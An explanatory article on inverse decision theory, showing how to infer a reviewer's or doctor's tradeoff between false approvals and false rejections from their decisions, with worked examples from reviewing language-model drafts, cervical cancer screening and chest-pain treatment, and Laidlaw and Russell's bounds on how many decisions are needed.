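# Inferring a human rater's tradeoff between false approvals and false rejections from approve-or-reject decisions

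## Approval under uncertainty and the cost of the two errors

Inverse decision theory is a way to infer how a person weighs two kinds of mistake from the choices they make when the right answer is unclear. Kalatu Davies, Richard Swartz and colleagues introduced it in the mid-2000s to study doctors' treatment decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) published the first statistical analysis of it in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, including a proof of how many decisions an observer needs to see. The method applies whenever someone must answer yes or no on incomplete evidence, as people who review the output of AI systems often must.

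Suppose a help desk reviewer approves or rejects answers that a language model has drafted for customers. One draft explains a refund rule. It reads well and matches what the reviewer remembers of the policy, but the reviewer has no time to look it up. The draft is probably right. Whether to approve it depends on how probable that is, how bad it would be to approve a draft that should have been rejected (a false approval), and how bad it would be to reject one that was fine (a false rejection).

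### From four costs to one number

A reviewer either approves or rejects an output, and the output is either acceptable or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Let Y = 1 if the output is acceptable and Ŷ = 1 if the reviewer approves it. Each outcome has a cost C, with the decision as the first subscript and the truth as the second. The figures below are invented and are in minutes of staff time.

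| | Output acceptable (Y = 1) | Output unacceptable (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve (Ŷ = 1) | C₁₁ = 2 | C₁₀ = 95 (false approval) |
| Reject (Ŷ = 0) | C₀₁ = 12 (false rejection) | C₀₀ = 5 |

Correct decisions also take time. Reading and approving a good draft takes two minutes, and sending back a bad one takes five because the reviewer has to explain why. Good judgement can't save those minutes, so the loss from an error is only the time it adds to them. Approving a bad draft takes 95 minutes in total, so the loss is 95 − 5 = 90. Rejecting a good draft takes 12, so the loss is 12 − 2 = 10. Of these times, only the two differences affect the choice, and only through their ratio, since counting in seconds would multiply both by 60 and change no decision.

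Laidlaw and Russell prove the general version. The expected cost of any decision rule equals a constant times its expected cost under a much simpler table, plus another constant. The simpler table has zeros for correct decisions, c for a false approval and 1 − c for a false rejection, where

c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ + C₀₁ − C₀₀ − C₁₁).

The multiplying constant is the denominator of that fraction. The added constant is the average cost of deciding everything correctly, which is the same for every rule, so both tables rank all rules in the same order. As long as each correct decision is cheaper than the corresponding mistake, c lies strictly between 0 and 1. This number is the loss parameter. For the help desk it is 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.9, which makes a false approval nine times as bad as a false rejection. (The raw entries, 95 and 12, would have suggested about eight.)

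### The threshold rule

Write x for everything the reviewer has noticed about a draft, and q(x), or q for short, for the true probability that a draft with those features is acceptable. This is the posterior probability. Approving goes wrong with probability 1 − q and then costs c, so its expected loss is c(1 − q). Rejecting goes wrong with probability q and then costs 1 − c, for an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Approving is at least as good when

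c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q.

Expanding both sides produces a −cq term on each, which cancels to leave c ≤ q. The best policy is therefore to approve exactly when q, the probability that the output is acceptable, is at least c. When q equals c, the two expected losses are equal and either decision is optimal. Laidlaw and Russell show that any rule that departs from this threshold when q ≠ c has a strictly higher expected loss if those cases ever occur.

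For the reviewer with c = 0.9, approving a draft with q = 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The reviewer therefore rejects the draft, even though four out of five such drafts are fine. Measured in time, the average loss on such drafts is 20.6 minutes for approving and 10.6 minutes for rejecting. At q = 0.95, the expected losses are 0.045 for approving and 0.095 for rejecting, so the reviewer approves the draft. A colleague who thought the two errors equally bad (c = 0.5) would approve both drafts. The two reviewers disagree only on drafts with a posterior probability between 0.5 and 0.9.

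A strict threshold can reject many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a language model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and attaches a confidence score to each. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones. Only a reviewer with a high c might accept that loss.

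### Running the rule backwards

Inverse decision theory infers c from a list of outputs, the posterior probability of each and the reviewer's decision on each. If the reviewer rejected drafts at 0.60, 0.80 and 0.87 and approved drafts at 0.93 and 0.97, then c is between 0.87 and 0.93. This means the reviewer treats a false approval as about 7 to 13 times as bad as a false rejection. A further decision at 0.90 would halve the range for c, but one at 0.99 would not narrow it.

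Some methods ask people about their preferences directly, by having them choose between explicit tradeoffs. Laidlaw and Russell point out that such comparisons are hard to judge in the abstract, and that people choose differently when a risk is described to them than when they experience it. Observed decisions are also often easier to get than an expert's time.

The other obvious alternative is to train a classifier to imitate the reviewer without estimating c. This is enough for some purposes, but a classifier trained on verdicts about refund questions has little basis for judging legal notices if the model starts drafting those. An estimate of c can still be used for the new drafts, provided the reviewer weighs the two errors the same way there and someone can estimate how likely the drafts are to be acceptable. A company can also compare its reviewers' c with the one it wants. Laidlaw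 and Russell give the similar example of emergency doctors, for whom guidelines exist on how to trade one treatment error against another. Finally, an imitation copies the reviewer's oversights along with their values, while someone who knows c can build an automated reviewer that serves the same aims but makes fewer mistakes because it uses the evidence better.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have studied a closely related problem since the 1950s under the name signal detection theory. In the standard model, which Landy describes in *Signal Detection Theory*, an observer reduces everything seen and heard to a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number varies by chance but is higher on average when the signal is present. If an acceptable output counts as the signal, the evidence follows one bell curve for acceptable outputs and another, with a lower mean, for unacceptable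 ones.

The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the rater's sensitivity, d′. It measures how well the rater can tell the two kinds of output apart, regardless of how willing the rater is to approve. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the rater switches from rejecting to approving. Textbooks usually write the criterion as c too, but it is a different quantity from the loss parameter c. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed the same division for people who oversee AI, separating how well they detect errors from how readily they report an error on given evidence.

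Landy derives the best place for the criterion. With π for the share of outputs that are acceptable, and in the terms used above, the rater should approve when

(likelihood ratio of the evidence) ≥ c/(1 − c) × (1 − π)/π.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is for an acceptable output than for an unacceptable one. The right side of the inequality is the cost ratio multiplied by the odds that an output is bad before anyone has looked at it. The inequality is equivalent to the threshold rule, because multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior odds of a good output gives q/(1 − q), which is at least c/(1 − c) exactly when q is at least c.

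The longer form is useful because it separates the criterion from the preference. With c = 0.9, the cost ratio is 9. If 80% of a model's drafts are acceptable, the reviewer should require a likelihood ratio of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. If a better model takes over and 95% are acceptable, the required ratio drops to about 0.47, so the reviewer should now approve some drafts even though the evidence leans against them. The reviewer looks more lenient, but c has not changed. The best criterion also depends on sensitivity, d′. Measured from the midpoint between the two curves, it is the natural logarithm of the required likelihood ratio, divided by d′. For a ratio of 2.25, that is 0.81 when d′ is 1 and 0.41 when d′ is 2. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, warn that criterion and sensitivity are not independent for someone who decides well, though many users of the theory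 treat them as if they were.

### Why accuracy reveals neither

The usual measure of a rater's performance is the share of correct decisions, but very different raters can have the same share. Lynn and Barrett give the example of two observers with the same sensitivity (d′ = 2), one with a lenient criterion of −0.5 and one with a strict criterion of +0.5. Both are right about 80% of the time when good and bad cases are equally common. The lenient rater approves 93% of acceptable outputs and 31% of unacceptable ones, while the strict rater approves 69% and 7%. A rater with a neutral criterion and slightly lower sensitivity (d′ ≈ 1.8) would have the same accuracy as both. If a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the lenient rater's errors do about three times as much harm as the strict rater's.

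Language models show the same pattern when they make the decisions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that tests whether models know when to call an external tool. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost equal balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on cases that need the tool and the accuracy on cases that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples.

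The most accurate criterion is not always the best one. In another of Lynn and Barrett's simulations, a correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 15 and a miss loses 1. A false alarm therefore scores 25 points less than a correct decision, and a miss scores 11 less, so c is 25/36, or about 0.69. With a neutral criterion, 84% of decisions are correct and the average score is 7.1 points per decision. With a stricter criterion of 0.4, only 82% are correct, but the average score is 7.5. The general formula puts the best criterion at ln(25/11)/2 ≈ 0.41, which agrees with the simulation.

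An analyst therefore needs at least separate approval rates for good and bad outputs, and even these can't separate how bad a rater considers each error from how often the rater expects outputs to be good. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged cases such as skin lesions or suspected deepfakes with advice from an AI system. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates imply a sensitivity of only about 0.43, and that people switched to the AI's answer when the evidence favoured it by at least about 1.3 to 1. The AI was right in 21 disagreements for every 13 in which it was wrong. Dividing 1.3 by 13/21 gives a cost ratio of about 2.1, or c ≈ 0.68, as though wrongly taking the advice were about twice as bad as wrongly refusing it. This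 calculation is rough because pooled rates hide differences between people and between tasks. People would also have behaved the same way if they had thought both errors equally bad but believed that the AI was right in only 43% of disagreements, when the true figure was 62%.

### What the inference takes for granted

The rival reading can also explain the decisions because they depend on the rater's beliefs as well as on the costs of the two errors. An analyst must make five assumptions to infer c from the decisions.

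The inference assumes that the analyst knows the posterior probability q for each decision. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the rater and the analyst both know the joint distribution of evidence and correct answers, and they concede that this is rarely so in practice. For AI outputs, someone has to estimate q from an answer key or an expert panel, and the estimate has to be based on the evidence the rater had. An analyst who has also run hidden tests on a piece of code has different probabilities from the reviewer who only read it.

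The inference assumes that the rater's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that of the outputs the rater thinks are 80% likely to be acceptable, 80% are. People who read language models' answers are often not calibrated. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants mostly overestimated how accurate the models were on multiple-choice questions. A reviewer with c = 0.9 who feels 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time will approve them, and the analyst will mistake this overconfidence for leniency and estimate c at 0.7 or lower.

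The inference assumes that the rater applies one threshold consistently and puts it where expected loss is lowest. If a tired reviewer approves an item with a 0.85 probability of being good and rejects one with a 0.92 probability, no single threshold fits both decisions. A consistent reviewer may still have the threshold in the wrong place. In the experiments reported in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, people moved their criteria in response to rewards and expectations, but not far enough to earn the most. A rater who moves only part of the way to the best threshold for a 9-to-1 cost ratio will seem to have a lower ratio.

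A rater's c can be inferred only if enough of the cases are borderline. If every output is plainly good or plainly bad, all sensible raters make the same decisions, whatever their c. Calibration does not help. Yona and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated confidence score that is always 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, but is useless for telling good answers from bad. A rater relying only on that score would approve everything or reject everything, and the analyst would learn only whether c is above or below 0.6.

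The inference also assumes that c stays the same throughout the record. It may vary if the reviewer considers billing errors more serious than spelling errors, or if a customer complaint makes later false approvals seem worse. The threshold can also shift while the costs stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines whether longer explanations of how an AI system reached its recommendation make overseers quicker to reject it.

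## What cervical cancer screening practice implies about the cost of errors

The first work on inverse decision theory analyzed a procedure that doctors already accepted, rather than a record of one person's decisions. The aim was to find how bad each kind of error would have to be for that procedure to be the best one available. Kalatu Davies wrote a doctoral thesis on the method in 2005 and developed it with Richard Swartz, Dennis Cox and others at Rice University and the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. They applied it to cervical precancer, abnormal cells on the cervix that can turn into cancer if untreated.

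Doctors look for these cells in stages. The standard of care analysed in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2004) starts with a Pap smear, in which a laboratory examines cells from a woman's cervix. If the result is positive, a doctor inspects the cervix under magnification (colposcopy). If that is also positive, the doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy), and only a positive biopsy leads to treatment. Each extra stage spares some healthy women unnecessary treatment, but it costs money, causes discomfort and may miss a woman who has the disease.

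Decision theory can work out the best procedure from how common the disease is, how often each test is right, and how bad each outcome is (its loss). The first two can come from data. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) point out in *Inverse decision theory* that the losses are harder to determine because they mix harm to patients with economic costs. Few doctors could say how many biopsies are worth doing to prevent one missed case. Swartz and colleagues therefore assumed that the accepted procedure was optimal and looked for all the losses that would make it so.

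Doctors had long known the forward version of the problem, which is to derive the decision threshold from the benefits and harms. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If B is nine times H, the doctor should treat when the probability is above 10%. The threshold equals H/(H + B), which is the loss parameter c if treating corresponds to approving and having the disease corresponds to being acceptable. An unnecessary treatment is then a false approval, and a missed case is a false rejection. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of testing first, which creates two thresholds between which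 testing is the best choice.

### Why a few test results give only a range

Suppose 1,000 women each have a Pap smear and a colposcopy, and 100 of them have disease that needs treatment. In this invented example, the Pap smear is positive for 70% of the women with disease and 10% of the others. Colposcopy is positive for 90% of the women with disease and 40% of the others, and the two tests err independently.

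| Pap smear | Colposcopy | With disease | Without disease | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 63 | 36 | 0.636 |
| Positive | Negative | 7 | 54 | 0.115 |
| Negative | Positive | 27 | 324 | 0.077 |
| Negative | Negative | 3 | 486 | 0.006 |

A doctor who treats only the women in the top row behaves optimally for any c between 0.115 and 0.636. The doctor would make the same decisions whether an unnecessary treatment were about an eighth as bad as a missed case or 1.75 times as bad. Observing more women would not narrow this range, because they would all fall into the same four groups, so the loss parameter is only partially identified.

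The width of the range for c depends on which women the doctor treats. If the doctor treats every woman with a positive Pap smear, c must lie in the narrow range between 0.077 and 0.115. If the doctor instead treats every woman with a positive colposcopy, whatever her Pap result, no value of c fits, because the doctor treats women with a 7.7% chance of disease and leaves others with an 11.5% chance untreated.

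Someone who approves AI-written code based only on whether two automated checks passed is in the same position. A third check would sort the code into up to eight groups and might narrow the range. Laidlaw and Russell later worked out when richer evidence narrows the range to a single value.

Sometimes it is enough to know a range for how much worse one error is than the other. When American guidelines added a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer, Katki, Schiffman and colleagues worked out the risk levels implicit in existing practice, which relied on the Pap smear alone (*Benchmarking CIN 3+ risk as the basis for incorporating HPV*, 2013). Doctors already referred women for colposcopy at a 5.2% risk of severe precancer or cancer within five years, and told women with a 0.26% risk to come back in three years. If the only choice is whether to refer,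 the threshold lies between those two figures, so a missed case could be anywhere from 18 to about 380 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

The range between the two benchmarks is wide, but the risks for the new test results fell outside it. Women with a borderline Pap smear and a positive HPV test had a risk of 6.8%, so consistency required referring them. Women who were negative on both tests had a risk of 0.08%, which Katki and colleagues thought justified a longer wait, such as five years. The two benchmarks would not have settled whether to refer a group with a risk of 2%.

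### From a procedure to a region of losses

The full screening problem has more than one unknown, because the analyst has to consider the cost of each test as well as the loss from treating a healthy woman and the loss from missing a diseased one. The expected loss of any procedure is the sum of these quantities, each multiplied by how often the procedure incurs it. Once the analyst has estimated those frequencies, the sum is linear in the unknown losses.

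The analyst then requires the expected loss of the accepted procedure to be no higher than that of any rival. Each rival gives one linear inequality. The combinations of losses that satisfy all the inequalities form a region, and any combination in it would make the accepted procedure a rational choice.

In the invented example, only the 160 women with a positive Pap smear have a colposcopy under the standard of care. Doctors biopsy the 99 whose colposcopy is also positive, and treat the 63 whose biopsy confirms disease. Assume that the biopsy is never wrong, and measure harms and benefits in units of the harm of one biopsy. Let C be the net harm of treating a healthy woman and B the net benefit of treating a diseased one.

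- One rival is to skip the biopsy and treat all 99 women. This saves 99 biopsies but treats 36 healthy women, so the standard is at least as good only if 36C ≥ 99, or C ≥ 2.75.
- Another is to biopsy all 160 women with a positive Pap smear. This takes 61 more biopsies and finds 7 more cases, so the standard is at least as good only if 7B ≤ 61, or B ≤ 8.7.

Together, the two inequalities give C/B ≥ 2.75/8.7, or about 0.32, though neither alone constrains C/B. There is no upper limit because, with a perfect biopsy, doctors who follow the standard never treat a healthy woman, so the standard remains optimal however bad that mistake would be.

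Swartz and colleagues did the calculation in 2004 with test accuracies from the medical literature and a sample of 624 women. Working backwards through the sequence of tests, they found that treating women straight after a positive colposcopy is better than the standard of care if the net loss from treating a healthy woman is less than 1.4 times the added cost of a biopsy. The multiplier in the simplified example was 2.75, the number of biopsies for each healthy woman spared treatment. By the same reasoning, a multiplier of 1.4 would mean that about 71% of the women who reached the biopsy had no disease to treat.

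They then used linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity under linear constraints, to bound C/B. The lower bound was 0.0862. Since C/B is the cost ratio c/(1 − c), this implies that c is at least 0.079 and that a missed case is at most 11.6 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Few other estimates were available for comparison. *A comparison of C/B ratios from studies* (Cantor, Sun and colleagues, 1999) had searched the medical literature and found only two studies that calculated such a ratio explicitly. Another eleven relied on an overall educated guess. The ratios ranged from 0.0025 for tuberculosis screening to 2.7 for restoring decayed teeth, and were below 0.05 for directly life-threatening but curable conditions.

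Swartz and colleagues concluded that the ratio for cervical precancer was higher than earlier reports had suggested, and that the standard of care had a high benefit relative to its cost. The second conclusion does not follow from the bound, because a lower bound on C/B limits how large the benefit can be and is compatible with a benefit smaller than the harm.

The bounds also depend heavily on the estimated accuracy of the tests. *Persistent High-Risk HPV Positivity Without Confirmed CIN2+* (Gavril, Matasariu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled estimate that colposcopy detects about 75% of moderate or worse precancers, and one group of patients in which it detected only about half. Changing the detection rate in the invented example from 90% to 75% raises the lower bound on C/B from 0.32 to 0.60. The analyst would then infer a much stronger aversion to unnecessary treatment from the same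 procedure.

### When the implied losses look unreasonable

The Houston group reached opposite conclusions about the standard of care within two years. In 2006, Swartz and colleagues considered one alternative that others had proposed and found evidence in favour of the standard. In *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (2007), Davies, Cox and colleagues found that the standard was probably not optimal, and that requiring a confirmatory biopsy for every woman with a positive Pap smear would be better.

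The 2007 analysis used data on women who had come for a routine smear and women whom doctors had referred after a positive one. At least two readings of each biopsy determined whether the woman had disease, with a third if the first two disagreed. Davies and colleagues treated the accuracy of the tests as uncertain, which made the edges of the region uncertain too, so they concluded only that the standard was "probably" not optimal.

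An analyst can reject a procedure without stating exact losses. In the invented example, the standard is optimal only if finding a case is worth no more than 8.7 biopsies, so someone who thinks a missed precancer is clearly worse than that has a reason to prefer the rival. Davies and colleagues describe using the method both to learn about the losses from a trusted procedure and, as here, to check whether the losses required by a doubted procedure are reasonable.

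The calculation is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from it which use is appropriate. If a company finds that its reviewers' approval rule makes sense only when a false approval is half as bad as a false rejection, it may have discovered either what the reviewers value or that they are using a bad rule. To decide which, the company needs some independent idea of how bad each error is, but that is what it hoped to learn from the decisions.

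### Whose losses they are

There are good reasons to doubt that common practice in cervical screening is optimal. *Overuse of Cervical Cancer Screening Tests Among Women With Average Risk* followed commercially insured American women screened in 2013 and 2014, and found that nearly two-thirds had another screening within three years, which it classed as overuse. An analyst who assumed that these doctors weighed the two errors correctly would conclude that they considered a missed case extremely bad.

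Interviews with doctors suggest other explanations. Most of the physicians in *Disseminating a cervical cancer screening program through primary physicians in Hong Kong* said that the recommended three-year interval did not suit their practice, for clinical reasons or because they wanted to keep patients satisfied. One used the Pap smear as an occasion to screen for sexually transmitted diseases, which is a sensible reason to test more often but is unrelated to the cost of missing a precancer. *Correlates of premature pap test screening, under 25 years old* reports that French general practitioners will do a Pap smear if a young woman asks for one, even when they know that guidelines advise against it.

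Sometimes the losses that shape a decision are the doctor's own. *Unsatisfactory colposcopy* examined how specialists decide when they can't see the relevant part of the cervix properly. The stress of possibly missing a cancer deterred them from prolonged follow-up by smear alone, even for women with low-grade screening results. Fear of a lawsuit would have the same effect. Even if inverse decision theory recovered such a doctor's loss parameter correctly, the parameter would be a poor guide to what is best for the patient.

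Patients don't agree with each other either. *Management of the low-grade abnormal Pap smear* measured how women valued different courses of care after a mildly abnormal result, based on the risk they would accept to avoid a given state of health. Their answers varied widely, and their characteristics explained less than 20% of the variation. On average, early colposcopy scored 0.940 and waiting scored 0.932, and small changes in the values could make waiting score higher. A standard procedure that treats all these women alike can't be optimal for each of them, and the losses that would make it optimal overall may not be those of any actual patient or doctor.

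Even when the losses do belong to someone, they combine values with beliefs about treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues separate the two in one version of the treatment threshold, which is the rate of harm from treatment, multiplied by how heavily the patient weighs that harm, divided by the amount of harm from disease that treatment prevents. Suppose treatment seriously harms 2% of patients but reduces the share seriously harmed by disease from 40% to 20%. For a patient who weighs both harms equally, the threshold is 0.02/0.20, or 10%. It rises to 20% if the patient considers a harm from treatment twice as bad as a harm from disease, or if the doctor believes that treatment harms 4% of patients. The decisions alone don't show which of these raised the threshold.

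Differences between countries are somewhat easier to interpret, because they largely share the same evidence. When women keep testing positive for HPV but have no confirmed high-grade disease, some programmes repeat the test after a year, others refer them for colposcopy at the third positive test, and others refer them immediately if the virus is one of the two most dangerous types. Gavril and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how the programmes weigh hidden disease against the harms of looking for it, and partly to their resources. A programme with too few colposcopists may refer fewer women than one with the same values and more staff.

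Another approach is to study people who decide for themselves. *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences* proposed inferring patients' preferences from their decisions, and illustrated the method with the timing of liver transplants from living donors. Patients can still be wrong about their chances, but there is less doubt about whose preferences the decisions reflect.

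## An emergency doctor who uses all the evidence

In the screening studies, two or three test results sorted patients into a few groups, so even unlimited data could only narrow the cost ratio to a range. Laidlaw and Russell's running example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat each patient with chest pain for a heart attack. The doctor has much more detailed evidence, including age, medical history, a heart tracing and blood tests, so the probability of a heart attack can take almost any value. The analyst wants to know how bad the doctor considers each type of error.

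The uncertainty in this example is realistic. Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci (2019) report in *Time to Move On* that as few as 10% of emergency patients with chest pain turn out to have acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. They add that the initial history, examination and heart tracing alone can neither confirm nor exclude it.

As in the screening example, an unnecessary treatment is a false approval and a missed case is a false rejection. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment has c = 0.1. The results below are for an optimal doctor, who uses all the evidence, knows the true posterior probability for every patient and always follows the threshold rule. Doctors who ignore some of the evidence need a separate analysis.

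### How many decisions are enough

As with the help desk reviewer, the analyst looks for a threshold that reproduces all the doctor's decisions. The analyst can use any such threshold as Laidlaw and Russell's estimate, ĉ, because their guarantee covers all of them.

Statisticians already knew how many examples it takes to learn a threshold that predicts most future decisions, but that is a weaker goal than finding c. If only 1% of patients have a probability of a heart attack between 0.1 and 0.4, an analyst who puts the threshold at 0.4 when it is 0.1 will still predict 99% of the doctor's decisions. But the analyst will believe that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor considers it nine times as bad.

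To rule this out, Laidlaw and Russell require enough cases close to the threshold. In the simplest version of their Theorem 4.2, the posterior probabilities have a density of at least p_c everywhere within ε of c. The estimate is then within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions m satisfies

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε),

where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof needs only two patients. If the record includes a patient whose probability is between c and c + ε, the doctor treated that patient, so a consistent ĉ can't be above c + ε. If it also includes a patient whose probability is below c by no more than ε, the doctor left that patient untreated, so ĉ can't be below c − ε. Together, these bounds put ĉ within ε of c.

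We still need to work out how many patients it takes for both to turn up. Each new patient falls in the upper interval with probability at least p_c ε, so the chance that none of m independent patients does is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m ≤ e^(−p_c ε m). The formula for m makes this at most δ/2. The same holds for the lower interval, so the chance that at least one interval has no patient is at most δ.

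| Density near the threshold, p_c | Error allowed, ε | Chance of failure, δ | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 74 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 106 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |

Cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 1% takes only 32 more decisions. Halving the error takes twice as many decisions, whereas in an opinion poll it takes four times as many respondents. This is because the estimate of c depends only on the closest case on each side of the threshold, while a poll averages everyone's answers. The advantage depends on the doctor never making a careless decision, because even one in the wrong place can leave no threshold that fits all the decisions.

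The density matters as much as the precision. With p_c = 1, one patient in ten has a probability within 0.05 of the threshold, compared with one in a hundred when p_c = 0.1. A doctor will see many borderline patients when deciding before the blood results are back, but few when deciding after a nearly conclusive test. The analyst might need ten times as many of the later decisions to learn as much about the doctor.

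The density also depends on how common heart attacks are, because the posterior probabilities must average to the share of patients who have one. If that share is 10%, no more than 20% of patients can have a probability of 0.5 or higher. A doctor with a threshold of 0.1 will therefore usually be easier to study than one with a threshold of 0.7. For AI outputs, high probabilities are often more common than low ones. If 95% of a model's drafts are acceptable, at most 10% of them can have a posterior probability of 0.5 or lower. Reviews of that model will therefore tend to include many cases near a strict reviewer's threshold and few near a lenient reviewer's.

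This makes planning awkward, because the analyst can't know p_c without knowing roughly where c is. But once the decisions are in, the range of thresholds consistent with them shows how precise the estimate is. If an audit of 100 reviewed drafts leaves a range from 0.88 to 0.91, the estimate is good, but if the range is from 0.6 to 0.95, the auditor needs more drafts within it.

### What no method can do

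Laidlaw and Russell prove in Theorem 4.11 that no other estimator could do much better. They consider two decision-makers whose loss parameters are so far apart that no single estimate can be close to both.

Suppose one doctor has a threshold of 0.10 and the other a threshold slightly above 0.20. They see the same kinds of patients and decide differently only when a patient's probability falls between the two thresholds. If no such patient turns up, the doctors' records are identical. An analyst must then give the same estimate for both doctors, and that estimate will be off by more than 0.05 for at least one of them.

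With a density of 1, about 10% of patients fall between the thresholds, so the chance that none of m patients does is about 0.9^m. The analyst's failure rates for the two doctors must add up to at least that much. To keep both rates at or below 5%, 0.9^m can be at most 0.1, so the analyst needs at least 22 patients. With a density of 0.1, the analyst needs about 230. These figures are a little under a third of the 74 and 738 decisions that are always enough. Laidlaw and Russell show that, in general, the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to 1/(p_c ε), whatever method the analyst uses.

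In the extreme case, every patient arrives with conclusive evidence, so each posterior probability is 0 or 1. A doctor with c = 0.1 and a doctor with c = 0.9 then always make the same decisions. Therefore, for any method of inferring c, however many decisions it uses, there is some decision-maker whose c it misses by a wide margin at least half the time (Corollary 4.12).

Laidlaw and Russell illustrate this with everyday cases. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so an observer learns nothing from that decision about how someone weighs personal freedom against public health. People may disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result. Similarly, jurors who would all convict on irrefutable evidence may disagree when the evidence is circumstantial.

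Companies often check reviewers with items whose answers are obvious. These items show whether a reviewer is paying attention, but a reviewer with any c could get a perfect score. The same is true of code reviews when exhaustive tests have already settled whether the code works. Even if a reviewer approves all the code that passes and rejects all the code that fails, we can't tell what they would do with code that has no tests.

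The cases' probabilities have to be near the reviewer's own threshold, not just uncertain in general, as with the confidence score that is always 0.6.

### Why uncertainty helps

Researchers had expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to infer. Much of the earlier work was on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the rewards an agent is pursuing from its behaviour in a task with many steps. This problem is ill-posed because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended it to agents that can't see the full state of their surroundings. They described this as a greater challenge because the problem stays ill-posed and also becomes computationally intractable.

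Laidlaw and Russell show that inverse decision theory is a small special case of the problem Choi and Kim studied, with two hidden states and two actions. The patient either is or isn't having a heart attack, and the doctor either treats or doesn't. A standard way to handle hidden states is to treat the agent's belief as the state, so the doctor's state might be the belief that a heart attack is 12% likely, rather than the patient's actual condition.

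If the doctor could see the true condition, the only belief states would be 0 and 1. Watching the doctor's decisions in both would show only that treating is better when there is a heart attack and worse when there isn't, which the analyst had already assumed. When the condition is hidden, there can be a different belief state for every patient, and each new one adds an inequality. If the doctor treats at belief q, c is at most q, and if the doctor doesn't treat, c is at least q.

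But the number of unknowns stays the same, because the expected loss in every belief state is an average of the same few losses, weighted by the belief. A thousand belief states therefore give a thousand constraints on one number, c, whereas in an ordinary problem with a thousand states, an agent could have a thousand unrelated rewards.

Economists study attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between two lotteries and varying the odds until they switch. A doctor facing an uncertain diagnosis also chooses between two lotteries, one with a 1 − q chance of losing c and the other with a q chance of losing 1 − c. Laidlaw and Russell point out that a run of patients with different values of q naturally provides a series of such choices. With no uncertainty, the doctor only chooses between guaranteed outcomes.

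The result addresses only part of Choi and Kim's worry. It shows that uncertainty can make the problem less ill-posed, but not how much computation it takes to work out what an agent should do over many uncertain steps. That difficulty does not arise when the doctor makes one decision per patient. Laidlaw and Russell expect their insight to carry over to longer tasks, though their theorems cover only single decisions. The theorems therefore don't account for the reasons of a reviewer who approves one step of a project partly to see what happens next.

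### From an error in c to an error in the cost ratio

Laidlaw and Russell state their guarantee in terms of c, but most people find the cost ratio, c/(1 − c), easier to think about. The following conversion to that ratio is not in their paper, and it makes the guarantee look weaker for strict reviewers.

Suppose 74 decisions give an estimate of 0.9, accurate to within 0.05. The true c is then between 0.85 and 0.95, so the analyst knows only that the reviewer considers a false approval between 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7 and 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as bad as a false rejection. For the doctor with c near 0.1, the same uncertainty applies to how much worse the doctor considers missing a heart attack.

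The problem grows quickly as c approaches 1. An estimate of 0.99 means a ratio of 99, but with an error of 0.05, the ratio could be anything above about 16. Even an error of 0.003 allows ratios from about 76 to 142. A small error ε in c changes the ratio by a fraction of about ε/(c(1 − c)), so the precision an analyst needs depends on the threshold.

Estimating c to within 0.003 takes about 1,230 decisions if p_c = 1. It would take about 246 if the density near 0.99 were 5, which is quite possible for a good model, since nearly all its outputs have a high probability of being acceptable. It is harder to tell whether reviewers treat a dangerous approval as a hundred or a thousand times worse than a needless rejection, because those ratios correspond to c ≈ 0.990 and c ≈ 0.999.

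A small change in c can still matter a great deal in practice. Among the most doubtful cases approved, a reviewer accepts one bad output in a hundred at c = 0.99 but only one in a thousand at c = 0.999. An analyst can use c directly to predict decisions on new drafts, but will probably need the ratio, and the extra data it requires, to compare a reviewer's values with a company's policy.

### When the probabilities are themselves estimates

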